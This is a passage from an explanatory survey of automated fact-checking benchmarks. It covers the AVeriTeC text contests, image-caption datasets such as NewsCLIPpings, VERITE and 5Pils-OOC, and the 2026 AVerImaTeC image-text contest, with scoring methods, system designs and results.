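The organizers scored the two parts of the test set separately. The average score was 27% on the 1,000 older claims, which the error had not affected, and 30% on the newer ones. They did not think the leak had greatly helped any group of teams, partly because SynApSe, which had searched Google instead of the store, also did slightly better on the newer claims. They released a corrected store without the fact-checking articles and opened a new evaluation page for later work.

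The other teams' scores are less reassuring. Among the 15 systems whose designs the organizers list, the 12 that used the store scored five points higher on average on the newer claims, while the three that used Google scored about one point lower. Three systems are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Papelo was at a disadvantage because the verdicts it never gave were more common among the newer claims.

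TUDA_MAI led on both parts, with 61% and 64%, so its win does not depend on the leak. CTU AIC's third place may depend on it, because its score rose from 45% on the older claims to 55% on the newer ones. On the older claims alone, it would have come fifth, behind Dunamu-ml and Papelo.

### The 2025 contest

Most of the 2024 systems relied on closed models, which their owners could change or withdraw, so the results were hard to reproduce. These models also cost money to use, and fact-checking organizations often have little to spend on them. The second contest, described in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025), therefore allowed only open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each system had to run on a single graphics processor with 23 gigabytes of memory, without contacting any outside service, and average no more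 than a minute per claim.

Teams submitted their code, and the organizers ran it on a test set of 1,000 new claims from 2024, of which 71.9% were refuted. They also ran each system on 99 claims from outside the test set to check that no one had hard-coded the answers. Seven of the eight submissions ran successfully.

The organizers replaced METEOR with the recall part of Ev2R, in which a language model judges how many of the reference facts each submission covers. A correct verdict now counted only if recall was above 0.5. In the greenhouse example, if the judge treated each reference answer as one fact, a system that found the emissions for 2007 and 2017 but missed the later rise would have a recall of 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67. It would pass despite missing the fact that makes the claim misleading. If the judge split the answer about the rise into two facts, recall would fall to 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 and the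 same evidence would fail.

The new judge is still much less affected by surface changes. Akhtar and colleagues tested Ev2R by altering evidence in ways that should or should not affect its value. Adding redundant sentences changed recall by only 0.1%, while removing a significant part of the evidence lowered it by about 60%. However, replacing words with synonyms lowered recall by 11%, although the meaning stayed the same.

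In the contest itself, the correlation between the automatic score and human ratings of coverage rose to 0.404, based on 198 samples. The correlation with ratings of relevance was 0.244. The improvement for coverage is large, but both the judge and the human coverage ratings compare a submission with the reference evidence, so their agreement shows little about whether the score is fair to a system that reaches the right verdict using different evidence.

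The table combines the official results with the old scores that *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* reprints. No old score is available for OldJoe.

| Team | Seconds per claim | Old score (METEOR) | New score (Ev2R recall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 54 | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| HUMANE | 29 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Yellow Flash | 32 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| FZIGOT | 19 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| EFC | 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Checkmate | 23 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
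| Baseline | 34 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| OldJoe | 49 | – | 0.15 |

### How the 2025 winner worked

CTU AIC, a team from the Czech Technical University in Prague, won with a simpler system than most of its rivals used. The team kept almost the same method as in 2024 but replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters.

The system cuts the documents in the knowledge store into passages of up to 2,048 characters and finds the 40 whose embeddings are closest to that of the claim. From these it selects ten that are relevant but different from one another, to avoid giving the model the same news report repeatedly. It then adds the text before and after each passage, for a total of up to 60,000 characters, or about 33 pages.

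Qwen3 then writes up to ten questions with answers and source numbers, rates its agreement with each of the four verdicts on a scale from 1 to 5, and picks the most likely one, all in one pass. The questions come after the search, the reverse of the order in InFact. This works partly because the organizers had already used good questions to fill the knowledge store.

The win surprised the team, which had been fourth on the development leaderboard. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* attributes the win mainly to the use of long passages, because the baseline picked out single sentences and lost their context. A recent model and the change in scoring may also have helped. The choice of model made little difference in the team's test on the development set, where the same method scored 40% with GPT-4o, 39% with Llama 3.1 70B and 42% with Qwen3-14B.

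The winning system scored 33% on the test claims with Qwen3. When the organizers replaced Qwen3 with GPT-4o, it scored 27%, and with the smaller GPT-4o mini it scored 32%. Nobody had adapted the system to either GPT model, so the experiment does not establish that Qwen3 is the better fact-checker. Some of Qwen3's correct verdicts may also come from contamination, because the organizers estimate that its training data ran to March 2025, later than every claim in the test set.

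### Why 63% and 33% are not comparable

The winning score fell by almost half between the two contests, but the claims, the permitted models and the evidence score had all changed. CTU AIC's results give a rough idea of how much each change mattered, because its method stayed nearly the same. It scored 50% in 2024 and 33% in 2025. Its 2025 entry would have scored 41% under the old scoring, so about half of the 17-point drop came from the new scoring. The other nine points reflect the new claims, the smaller model and the absence of the 2024 leak. On the 2024 claims unaffected by the leak, CTU AIC scored 45%, four points more than its 2025 entry would have scored under the same scoring.

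No fixed correction would convert one year's scores into the other's. Under the new judge, CTU AIC scored eight points lower and the baseline, a reduced version of HerO, scored 30 points lower, while Yellow Flash scored nine points higher.

In 2024, systems averaged 29% on claims about numbers, the same as on claims about events. In 2025, they averaged 16% on numerical claims and 30% on claims about events. The organizers think the new judge contributed to this gap. Much of a METEOR score comes from matching the words around a figure, whereas a judge that compares facts should reject a wrong figure.

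### Verdict accuracy without an evidence test

Both contest scores combine verdicts with evidence, so they do not show how often the verdicts alone were right. *ClaimCheck* reports verdict accuracy for a range of systems on the 500 development claims, whose verdicts are public. The table adds the accuracy of always answering "refuted".

| System | Evidence | Verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | None | 46.8% |
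| Qwen3-4B | None | 52.0% |
| GPT-4o | None | 53.2% |
| Always "refuted" | None | 61.0% |
| InFact (GPT-4o) | Knowledge store | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o with web search | Web, no date limit | 74.6% |
| HerO (Llama 3.1 70B) | Knowledge store | 75.2% |
| ClaimCheck (Qwen3-4B) | Web, pages from before the claim | 76.4% |

Without evidence, GPT-4o reached 53.2% accuracy, which is lower than the score of a system that never reads the claim. Random guessing among the four verdicts would get only 25%. The paper takes GPT-4o's score as a sign that language models hold a good deal of relevant knowledge, but a model can also do well here by often guessing "refuted", and accuracy alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

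Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a home graphics card, scored 52.0% without evidence and 76.4% with evidence gathered by the ClaimCheck system. The second result is 15 points above the score for giving every claim the same verdict. ClaimCheck uses the model to plan web searches, summarize each useful page, combine the summaries, search again if something is missing and then choose a verdict.

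Finding the pages accounted for only part of the gain. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before it answers, and ClaimCheck uses this at every step. On a sample of 100 claims, the system got 75 right with the written reasoning and 54 without it. The lower score was hardly better than the bare model's, even though the system still had evidence. When the reasoning was switched off for one step at a time, the score fell most for summarizing pages (66 right) and choosing the verdict (65 right).

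GPT-4o with web search had an unfair advantage, because its search could not be limited by date and it often retrieved the fact-checking articles that AVeriTeC's annotators had worked from. It still got about a quarter of the verdicts wrong, perhaps partly because the annotators did not always agree with the journalists who wrote those articles.

ClaimCheck's lead over HerO is 1.2 percentage points, or six claims out of 500, which is too small to show that ClaimCheck is better. The development claims also date from 2020, and their verdicts have been public for years, so developers can adjust prompts to fit these claims, and the models' training data may include text about them.

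### Tests since the contests

In 2026, *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* tested the winning 2025 system, from CTU AIC, and the third-placed one, Yellow Flash's SANCTUARY, on other kinds of claims. On AVeriTeC, CTU AIC's system scored 54% with the old METEOR-based measure and SANCTUARY scored 22%. The order reversed on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, where SANCTUARY chose the right verdict for 70% of the claims and CTU AIC's system for 57%.

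Both contest systems had trouble with ClimateCheck, which pairs social media posts about the climate with 394,000 scientific abstracts. A much simpler model that read only the claim got 62% of the verdicts right, more than either system. Evidence that does not fit the claim can evidently make a system less accurate than it would be with no evidence. CTU AIC's search method was designed for a small evidence store per claim and probably also worked poorly on such a large collection. When the researchers replaced retrieved evidence with the annotators' evidence, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the models they tested, so search remained a major source of error.

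That study used Llama 3.1 and the 2025 contest systems. Like the work of Pavlíček and colleagues, it did not test the strongest models of 2026. A fair test of those models would need newer claims, because even the 2025 test set ends in December 2024. The 2026 contest used new material, but it switched to claims that combine an image and text.

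## NewsCLIPpings and VERITE: real photographs with the wrong caption

Five years before the AVeriTeC contest turned to images, researchers had a simpler test for image-text claims. A system receives one news photograph and one caption and must decide whether the caption is accurate or the photograph is out of context. The test has no verdict for cases with too little evidence. The best-known dataset of this kind is *NewsCLIPpings*, for which Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) used software to match captions with the wrong photographs.

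### How software picks a convincing wrong photograph

Luo and colleagues took photographs and captions from the Guardian, the BBC, USA Today and the Washington Post and did not alter them. A false pair combines a real caption with a real photograph of a different event.

Random photographs would make the test too easy. The team showed this with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the web. Like the embedding models that search AVeriTeC's documents, CLIP produces lists of numbers, but for images as well as texts. The similarity of two lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

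similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. A higher result means the content is more similar. Given a news caption, its own photograph and four random ones, CLIP picked the right photograph 97% of the time.

The team therefore searched for wrong photographs that resembled the right one in some way. One of their examples is a caption about the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant after Japan's earthquake and tsunami. Three search methods gave three different false pairs:

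1. CLIP compared the caption with other photographs and chose one of a flood in New York.
2. CLIP compared the caption with other captions and chose the photograph belonging to the closest one, which showed the president of a Japanese company.
3. A model that recognizes types of places looked for a scene like the one in the true photograph, and found a highway in Chile destroyed by an earthquake.

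A fourth method paired a caption with a photograph of the same person in a different setting, such as a caption about Angela Merkel with a photograph of her at a summit. To avoid pairs that happened to be true, the caption's original photograph and the new one had to be at least 30 days apart. In the other methods, the two photographs' captions also could not share any named person, place or organization.

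The team then used CLIP to filter the results. Suppose the Fukushima caption has a similarity of 0.27 with its own photograph. If a wrong photograph scores 0.29, the pair is hard, because CLIP scores the wrong photograph above the right one. If the best wrong photograph scores 0.22, the pair is easier. The team discarded the easier pairs with the widest gaps until the wrong photograph scored higher in exactly half of the remaining pairs.

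The full NewsCLIPpings dataset has 988,000 pairs of photographs and captions, but most later work uses a smaller version with equal numbers of pairs from each of the four methods and 7,264 test pairs. Every caption appears once with its own photograph and once with a wrong one, so a system that uses only the captions can do no better than 50% accuracy. A version of CLIP given only the photographs got 53%.

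People also found the test hard. Online workers judged 200 pairs with an average accuracy of 65.6%. They accepted 96% of the true pairs but caught only 35% of the false ones. Luo and colleagues had told them not to use a search engine, because one might have led them to the original news articles.

### Comparing the pair or searching the web

Content-only detectors have the same restriction as those workers. Evidence-based detectors search the web for earlier uses of the photograph and for pictures of the caption's subject.

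CCN, which Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz published in 2022, established the second approach. It runs an image search on the caption to find up to ten pictures, and a reverse image search on the photograph to find up to 19 pieces of text. It then compares the photograph with those pictures and the caption with that text. For the Cologne post, the first search might return recent pictures of Cologne, and the second might return the 2013 newspaper's caption about Passau.

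SNIFFER, from 2024, uses a multimodal language model trained to write news captions and then to spot mismatched ones, with training instructions written by GPT-4. It checks the caption for conflicts with the photograph, then with the retrieved text, and gives a verdict with a written explanation.

The table gives accuracies on NewsCLIPpings. The accuracies for the systems after CLIP come from *Similarity over Factuality* by Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), who also built AITR.

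| System | Year | Web search | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, trained on all the pairs | 2021 | No | 66.1% |
| Detector Transformer | 2023 | No | 77.1% |
| CCN | 2022 | Yes | 84.7% |
| SNIFFER | 2024 | Yes | 88.4% |
| RED-DOT | 2023 | Yes | 90.3% |
| AITR | 2024 | Yes | 93.3% |

Searching the web clearly helps on this dataset. RED-DOT, for example, scored 81.7% without web evidence, almost nine points less than with it. This difference doesn't show whether searching helps because the systems check the caption against what they find.

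### When half of the pair gives the answer away

A dataset of image-text claims can fail as a test if the image or the text alone reveals the label. Luo and colleagues found this problem in TamperedNews, an earlier dataset whose makers created false articles by swapping names. On a set of outdoor places, Luo and colleagues' text-only model picked the genuine article 96% of the time using just the names in each article. The original system, which also used the photographs, was right 76% of the time.

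COSMOS has the same weakness, although its test cases are real. It contains photographs that had appeared with two captions from different sources, and the task is to decide whether the captions agree. The labelled test set has 1,700 cases from news outlets and Snopes. According to *MultiCaption* (2026), most work on judging a claim against its image or video relies on COSMOS.

In *VERITE*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023) trained a detector to judge single captions from COSMOS. It was right 72.6% of the time when given only the caption and 61.8% when also given the photograph. In a sample of 200 cases, 41% paired a false statement, such as a claim about dead people voting, with a loosely related picture. The picture adds nothing to such a claim, so a detector can ignore it without losing accuracy.

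A newer dataset has the same problem. *NepOOC-M* (Khatiwada, 2026) pairs each of 545 photographs from Nepal with one accurate and one false caption. A text-only model reached a macro-F1 of 94.65%, and the best model that also saw the photographs reached 94.56%. When Khatiwada removed the punctuation from the captions and retrained the models, their scores fell by about 21 points. The accurate and false captions had differed in length and in how they ended, and the models had learned those differences. Using each photograph twice stopped models from relying on the photograph alone, but each caption had only one label, so models could still rely on the text alone.

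### How VERITE reuses images and captions

VERITE was designed to close off both shortcuts. Papadopoulos and colleagues began with 338 articles in which Snopes or Reuters had found a real photograph with a false caption. One showed a railway bridge that had collapsed into a river. Posts blamed the war in Ukraine in 2022, but the bridge had collapsed in Murmansk, Russia, in June 2020. The team made three pairs from this case:

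| Photograph | Caption | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Murmansk bridge | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | True |
| Murmansk bridge | Collapsed in 2022 during the war in Ukraine | Miscaptioned |
| A collapsed railway bridge in Chile | Collapsed in Murmansk in June 2020 | Mismatched |

(The dataset calls the third label "out-of-context", but miscaptioned photographs are out of context too in the usual sense of the term.)

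The Murmansk photograph appears in a true pair and a false one, and so does the accurate caption, so a system that recognizes either one must still check what it is paired with. The team also removed words such as "allegedly" and rewrote true and false captions in the same style. The dataset has 338 true, 338 miscaptioned and 324 mismatched pairs.

The protection is incomplete, because the false caption and the Chilean photograph each appear only once. When Papadopoulos and colleagues tested only true against miscaptioned pairs, a model given only the captions was right 64.8% of the time, more often than any model also given the photographs. They therefore advise against splitting VERITE into two-way tests, especially for miscaptioned pairs. When all three labels were used, no caption-only model exceeded 43.7%, while the best model given both inputs reached 52.1%, compared with about 33%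 for random guessing.

The mismatched pairs are also less realistic than the miscaptioned ones. The researchers found the wrong photographs through Google, so the photograph of the Chilean bridge may never have been used to mislead anyone.

Detectors trained on synthetic pairs did much worse on VERITE than on synthetic test pairs. One trained on the caption-matched part of NewsCLIPpings scored 84.3% on similar test pairs. On VERITE, it scored 72.0% at telling true pairs from mismatched ones and 54.6% at telling true pairs from miscaptioned ones, where guessing would get 50%. This detector did not search the web, so the result does not show whether web evidence would solve the problem.

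### Similarity or factual checking?

In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos and colleagues addressed that question with a deliberately simple system. It collects the same kind of web evidence as CCN and keeps only the closest picture and text. With the original photograph and caption, these make four items and six possible pairs. CLIP measures the similarity of each pair, and a small classifier uses only those six numbers.

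The classifier scored 90.0% on NewsCLIPpings, higher than SNIFFER and almost level with RED-DOT. It could not have compared dates or places, because its input was only the six similarities, not the text or images themselves. A variant did well with only about 710 training examples. AITR, the more complex system in the table above, combines the six similarities with CLIP's full representations of the images and texts, and scored about three points higher.

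The similarity between the photograph and its caption was enough on its own to reach 80.7% accuracy. This is surprising given how much filtering Luo and colleagues had done. A likely reason is that they filtered with a small version of CLIP, while the 2024 experiments used a larger one that could again detect a difference between true and false captions.

Searching raised the score further because a search for a pair from the BBC or the Guardian often finds the original article or one very like it. A true pair then closely resembles its own evidence, while a false pair does not. The median similarities show the pattern, and how it breaks down on VERITE:

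| Median similarity between | NewsCLIPpings: true | NewsCLIPpings: false | VERITE: true | VERITE: mismatched | VERITE: miscaptioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Photograph and found picture | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Caption and found text | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.46 |

Mismatched pairs in VERITE still stand out by the first two measures, and the classifier distinguished them from true pairs with 80.5% accuracy. Miscaptioned pairs look almost the same as true ones, or are even closer to their evidence. The classifier detected only 12% of them, and AITR detected 13%. The value of 0.46 may be high because the reverse image search finds pages that repeat the false caption or quote it to debunk it.

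The classifier would fail on the Cologne post in the same way, because "Cologne, 2024" differs from "Passau, 2013" in only a few words. The truth of the claim depends on those words, but they hardly change its similarity to the evidence.

Similarity can still be useful evidence. If a search finds the same photograph with the same caption in the newspaper that first published it, a human checker would also take that as support. But the method depends on the original being easy to find and on true captions being copied from the original caption. Low similarity could mean that the caption is false or that someone has written a new, accurate one.

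Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on synthetic tests alone and should look for proof that a detector responds to facts. Their evidence for this is strong. It shows that a detector can score highly on NewsCLIPpings without checking any facts, though it does not prove that SNIFFER or CCN work by similarity alone.

### What synthetic pairs are good for

The main argument for synthetic data is scale. Luo and colleagues could match 400,000 captions with photographs in one to two hours on eight graphics processors. VERITE's 1,000 pairs required manual work on fact checks dating back to 2001. Collections that small are rarely enough to train a detector, though they can be used to test one.

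Synthetic data also gives researchers control over the mix of examples, which in real fact checks depends on what journalists published. They can balance the labels, use every caption twice and change one type of mismatch at a time. This let Luo and colleagues show that people found photographs of the right person in the wrong setting the hardest to judge and mismatched scenes the easiest.

Better synthetic pairs can improve results on real cases too. For VERITE, Papadopoulos and colleagues used CLIP to match news photographs with misleading captions that people had posted on Reddit. Adding these pairs to the training data raised three-way accuracy from 47.7% to 52.1%. But if 710 examples are enough for a model to learn the similarity shortcut, another 70,000 of the same kind may only reinforce it. Synthetic pairs are therefore easier to justify as training data than as the final test.

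### 5Pils-OOC: fact-checked photographs from India and Africa

*COVE* (Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych, 2025) introduced a harder test built from 624 photographs that three fact-checking organizations had found with false captions. Many of the photographs come from India and Ethiopia. GPT-4 wrote an accurate caption for each one from details the fact-checkers had established. Pairing each photograph with its false and accurate captions gave 1,248 pairs. Because the accurate captions were new, a detector could not confirm them by finding a copy on the web.

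Tonglet and colleagues also built a new system, COVE, which tries to establish where a photograph comes from before it judges the caption:

1. It runs a reverse image search, looks for people and landmarks that have Wikipedia pages, and has a multimodal model describe the photograph.
2. Llama 3, an open language model, uses this material to answer seven questions, including who took the photograph, when, where and what event it shows.
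3. If the date or place is missing, the system tries to work it out from Wikipedia. A named event, for example, may reveal the year.
4. Llama 3 compares the caption with the answers and gives a verdict.

The table shows how COVE and three earlier detectors performed. Always giving the same answer would score 50% on either dataset.

| System | NewsCLIPpings accuracy | 5Pils-OOC accuracy | 5Pils-OOC: accurate captions recognized | 5Pils-OOC: false captions recognized |
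|---|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 42.8% | 50.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 81.4% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 86.4% | 26.1% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 33.0% | 83.3% |
| COVE, given the true origin | 95.1% | 95.9% | 99.7% | 92.1% |

The ranking on NewsCLIPpings did not predict the ranking on real cases. AITR fell by 41 points and missed three quarters of the false captions. Tonglet and colleagues report that AITR and RED-DOT labelled a pair out of context whenever the reverse image search had returned a caption. This rule cannot work on 5Pils-OOC, because both captions for each photograph have the same reverse search results.

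COVE would also be less useful to a newsroom than its lead suggests. It found most of the false captions but rejected two thirds of the accurate ones.

The last row of the table suggests that the main difficulty is finding out where a photograph came from. When Llama 3 was given this information, it judged nearly all captions correctly. Its score on accurate captions is inflated because GPT-4 had written them from the same details that Llama 3 received, but it also caught 92% of the false captions. In a sample of COVE's errors on 5Pils-OOC, 57% came from wrong details about the photograph, 37% from missing details, and only about 1% from mistakes in the final comparison. Many of the wrong details arose because CLIP linked photographs to unrelated Wikipedia pages, which did not happen with the mostly Western photographs in NewsCLIPpings.

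These scores probably understate what a search-based system could do. To keep the comparison fair, Tonglet and colleagues gave every system only the titles of the web pages it found, without the publication dates that would refute a caption like the one in the Cologne post. They also expect stronger language models to improve COVE's results.

### Do the detectors help people?

*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) points out that earlier work had not established whether detectors help people who come across out-of-context images. Tonglet and colleagues had tested this with six students, who judged 90 new captions for 30 photographs, first without help and then with a detector's output for an older false caption of the same photograph.

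With SNIFFER's explanations, one group's accuracy rose from 38.9% to 60.0%. With COVE's account of where each photograph came from, the other group's rose from 34.4% to 85.6%. SNIFFER's explanations often covered only what was wrong with the old caption, which did not help if the new one was wrong in another way. Of the 90 captions, 68 were false, so calling every caption false would have scored 75.6%, better than the group with SNIFFER. The photographs also came from NewsCLIPpings, and the detector had already caught every old false caption. On photographs like those in 5Pils-OOC, where COVE is often wrong about the origin, its output could mislead people.

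### Recent results

Newer detectors have made little visible progress on NewsCLIPpings, where scores were already above 90%. *SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 91.2%, slightly below AITR's 2024 accuracy of 93.3%, although *SAFE-MR* used a different set of 5,000 test pairs.

Results on VERITE leave more room for improvement. A lightweight model in *A parameter-efficient three-branch architecture for multimodal misinformation detection with limited annotations* (2025) reached 79.6% accuracy without training on any VERITE pairs, ahead of GPT-4o and several specialized detectors. Ni's system reached a macro-F1 of 75.8% on all 1,000 pairs, with the two false labels merged into one. A version with the same evidence but without the system's new components scored 4.9 points lower. Ni used evidence for all the VERITE pairs to develop rules for annotators, but not to train the system. These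 figures are not comparable with the similarity classifier's 80.5%, because its test did not include miscaptioned pairs.

SAFE-MR's main innovation is that it can decline to answer. One part estimates whether the caption is false, and another whether the evidence is sufficient to decide. Ni gives the example of an aerial photograph of a 2018 flood in Kurashiki, Japan, with an invented caption that places it in another city in 2025. A news report of a flood in that city matches the caption's topic but does not link the photograph to it, so the system should abstain. If the system finds the photograph's original record, it should call the caption false.

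Ni tested SAFE-MR on 600 posts while removing evidence or adding irrelevant, conflicting or misleading material. When SAFE-MR left the most doubtful fifth of the cases undecided, it got 8.5% of the rest wrong. The error rate was 13.8% when the same share was left out based on the system's ordinary confidence in its verdicts.

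## AVerImaTeC: claims made by an image and a text together

*AVERIMATEC* (Cao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies the AVeriTeC method to 1,297 image-text claims. Its dataset, which the 2026 contest used, records the questions and web pages that lead to each verdict, so researchers can check whether a system had good grounds for its answer. NewsCLIPpings, VERITE and 5Pils-OOC lack these records and test only whether a system can tell a true caption from a false one.

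### From a fact check to questions about a photograph

The team started from 2,353 fact-checking articles and followed AVeriTeC's five phases, including the blind check of the evidence. Annotators dropped claims whose image was manipulated or played no part in the fact-check. These rules would exclude a doctored picture of a flood but allow the Cologne post.

One of the claims comes from a Facebook post of 12 August 2020. It shows Kamala Harris between two people, with the text "Kamala Harris with her parents and she is not a black American." The annotators recorded five questions and answers:

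1. When did the photograph appear? In 2016.
2. Were Harris's parents alive in 2016? Her mother died in 2009.
3. Who are the people in the photograph? Harris and two supporters, Suneil and Rohini Parulekar, at the 2016 Pratham gala.
4. What is Harris's ethnic background? She has Jamaican and Indian parents.
5. Can someone with Jamaican or Indian parents be a black American? Yes.

The verdict is "refuted" for two reasons. The first three answers show that the people beside Harris are not her parents, and the last two refute the statement about her. The first two answers, the year of the photograph and the year of her mother's death, contradict the post only when combined. The original AVeriTeC baseline evaluated each piece of evidence separately, so it would miss such a refutation.

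Each claim has an average of 2.9 questions, and 62.5% of the questions concern an image. Annotators often used reverse image search to answer the image questions. Nearly all answers are text, and only 1.6% are images.

A second group of annotators repeated the work on 100 claims. Free-marginal kappa was 0.742, which implies that the two groups chose the same verdict for about 81% of the claims. The figure for AVeriTeC was lower, at 0.619. But Fleiss' kappa, which adjusts for how common the "refuted" verdict is, was 0.450, below AVeriTeC's 0.503, so the higher free-marginal kappa does not show that these claims are easier to judge.

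The groups also found much of the same evidence. Three experienced annotators compared the two sets of questions and answers and found that the second set covered 74.7% of the first.

### Nearly every claim is refuted

| | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 793 | 152 | 352 |
| End date | 31 May 2023 | 31 Jul 2023 | 21 Mar 2025 |
| Refuted | 95.3% | 92.8% | 78.1% |
| Supported | 1.6% | 2.6% | 13.9% |
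| Not enough evidence | 2.3% | 3.9% | 6.0% |
| Conflicting evidence/cherry-picking | 0.8% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

A system that always answers "refuted" gets 141 of the 152 development claims right. The two best systems in the 2026 contest scored slightly lower on verdicts alone. *VILLAIN at AVerImaTeC* (Jung, Yoon and Park, 2026) reports 138 correct verdicts (90.8%) for the winner, and *Take It All* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) reports 137 (90.1%) for the runner-up.

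These systems still recognized some claims that a constant answer of "refuted" would get wrong. The runner-up, for example, recognized three of the four supported claims. But four claims are too few to measure how well a system recognizes supported claims, and they barely affect accuracy. Macro-F1 would be more informative, since always answering "refuted" scores only 24% on the development set and 22% on the test set.

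The imbalance also affects training. Upravitelev and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, an open multimodal model, on the AVerImaTeC training claims. Its verdict accuracy rose from 69.7% to 71.1%, but it recognized only one of the four supported claims, down from three. The model had probably learned to answer "refuted" more often.

### What counts as enough evidence

Like the text contests, this one uses an evidence-conditioned score. The scoring program first turns each reference question and answer into a statement, such as "this photograph appeared in 2016", with the photograph attached. A language model then checks which of these statements the system's evidence covers, much as in the 2025 text contest. If a reference statement includes an image, a second step rates from 0 to 10 how similar that image is to the one the system submitted, and a rating below 8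 cancels the match.

The evidence score is the share of reference statements that the system matched, and it must be at least 0.3. For a claim with three reference statements, one match is enough (0.33). The Harris claim has five, so a system needs two matches (0.4).

A system could get credit for the Harris claim by matching only the two statements about her ethnic background, without investigating the photograph. A system that matched only the statement naming the Parulekars would score 0.2 and get no credit, even though that statement alone shows that the photograph is not of her parents. Tariq and Kementchedjhieva (2026), who entered the contest, object in *REVEAL* that such rules hide how often a system correctly identifies misinformation from partial evidence. On the development set, their system had a verdict accuracy of about 73% but a contest score of only 30%. However, much of that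 accuracy could come from the most common verdict, which is easy to get right, so the stricter contest score is still the better guide.

### Results with retrieved and reference evidence

Cao and colleagues built several baselines that write questions and choose a tool to answer each one. The tools are a reverse image search, a web search for text, a web search for images and a multimodal model that takes the picture as input. The table shows each baseline's best contest score with evidence it found itself and its score with the reference evidence.

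| Models | Retrieved evidence | Reference evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B with Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 9% | 78% |
| Always "refuted" | – | 78% |

Gemini's score of 82% is only four points higher than always answering "refuted" would give, but that strategy would get every supported claim wrong, and Gemini labeled 92% of them correctly. The weaker models often failed to label false claims as refuted even when given the right evidence.

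The figures for retrieved evidence depend partly on the threshold. Gemini's 17% would be 10% with a threshold of 0.4 instead of 0.3.

For about 13% of the images, the reverse image search found no page from before the claim. Some pages, such as Instagram posts, did not let the program copy their text. Some questions, such as when Harris's mother died, cannot be answered from the photograph and require a web search. The models tended to look for answers to such questions in the image, and one of the Qwen baselines did this for 30% of its questions.

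In one setup, Gemini's questions resembled the annotators' more closely than Gemma's did, but its evidence was worse. Gemini relied more on questions that needed a reverse image search, and 62.6% of those had no answer in the search results, compared with 31.6% for Gemma.

### The 2026 contest

Fourteen teams submitted results on the development claims, and six went on to the hidden test set. All six beat the baseline, according to *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026).

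| Rank | Team | Main model | Evidence score | AVerImaTeC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | HUMANE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| 2 | ADA-AGGR | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.463 | 0.537 |
| 3 | CTU AIC | GPT-5.1 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| 4 | XxP | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.270 | 0.256 |
| 5 | REVEAL | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.277 | 0.236 |
| 6 | fv | – | 0.163 | 0.159 |
| – | Baseline | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.171 | 0.114 |

HUMANE got credit for 192 claims and ADA-AGGR for 189, both far ahead of the other teams. When Jung and colleagues scored HUMANE's system five times on the development set, the results had a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a lead of less than one point is effectively a tie.

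As in the text contests, the organizers used the annotators' questions and answers to help fill the knowledge store, which inflates the scores. Contamination may inflate them further, since only 22 test claims date from after Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge cutoff. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (2026) reports that contamination can raise macro-F1 on multimodal fact-checking by up to 11 points.

Of the top two teams, HUMANE wrote 20 questions per claim, while ADA-AGGR wrote only one. ADA-AGGR ran every search method on every claim so that no model could choose the wrong one. It then combined five text passages with the most relevant images, which a multimodal model described in words. In tests with the trained Qwen3-VL model, removing the text search cut the contest score from 34% to 17%, and removing the image search that used both the claim and the question cut it to 12%.

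With Gemini 3 Pro, ADA-AGGR took about six minutes per claim in the development set. With Qwen3-VL, it took almost eight minutes. Shrinking the images by a factor of eight cut the Qwen3-VL time to 76 seconds and lowered the score by only half a point, so fine visual detail evidently mattered little for most of these claims.

### One claim through HUMANE's system

HUMANE's system, VILLAIN, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro for everything except the search. Jung and colleagues illustrate it with a photograph of an old woman holding a baby and the claim, dated 15 January 2024, that she is 101 and has just given birth to her 17th child.

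1. The system searches two collections of text, one found with text queries and one found by reverse image search. It uses embeddings to pick 100 passages from each, and a second model narrows these down to ten. It also retrieves five images that fit the text and one that resembles the claim's photograph.
2. Gemini writes three reports. The first compares the claim's text with the text search results, and the second compares the photograph with the pages from the reverse image search. The third looks at all the evidence together for contradictions. Here it notes that some sites repeat the birth story, while others identify the woman as Rosa Camfield, photographed in 2015 with her great-granddaughter.
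3. Gemini turns the reports into questions and answers, five at a time, over four rounds. It sees the earlier pairs in each round, so it can follow up on them and avoid repetition.
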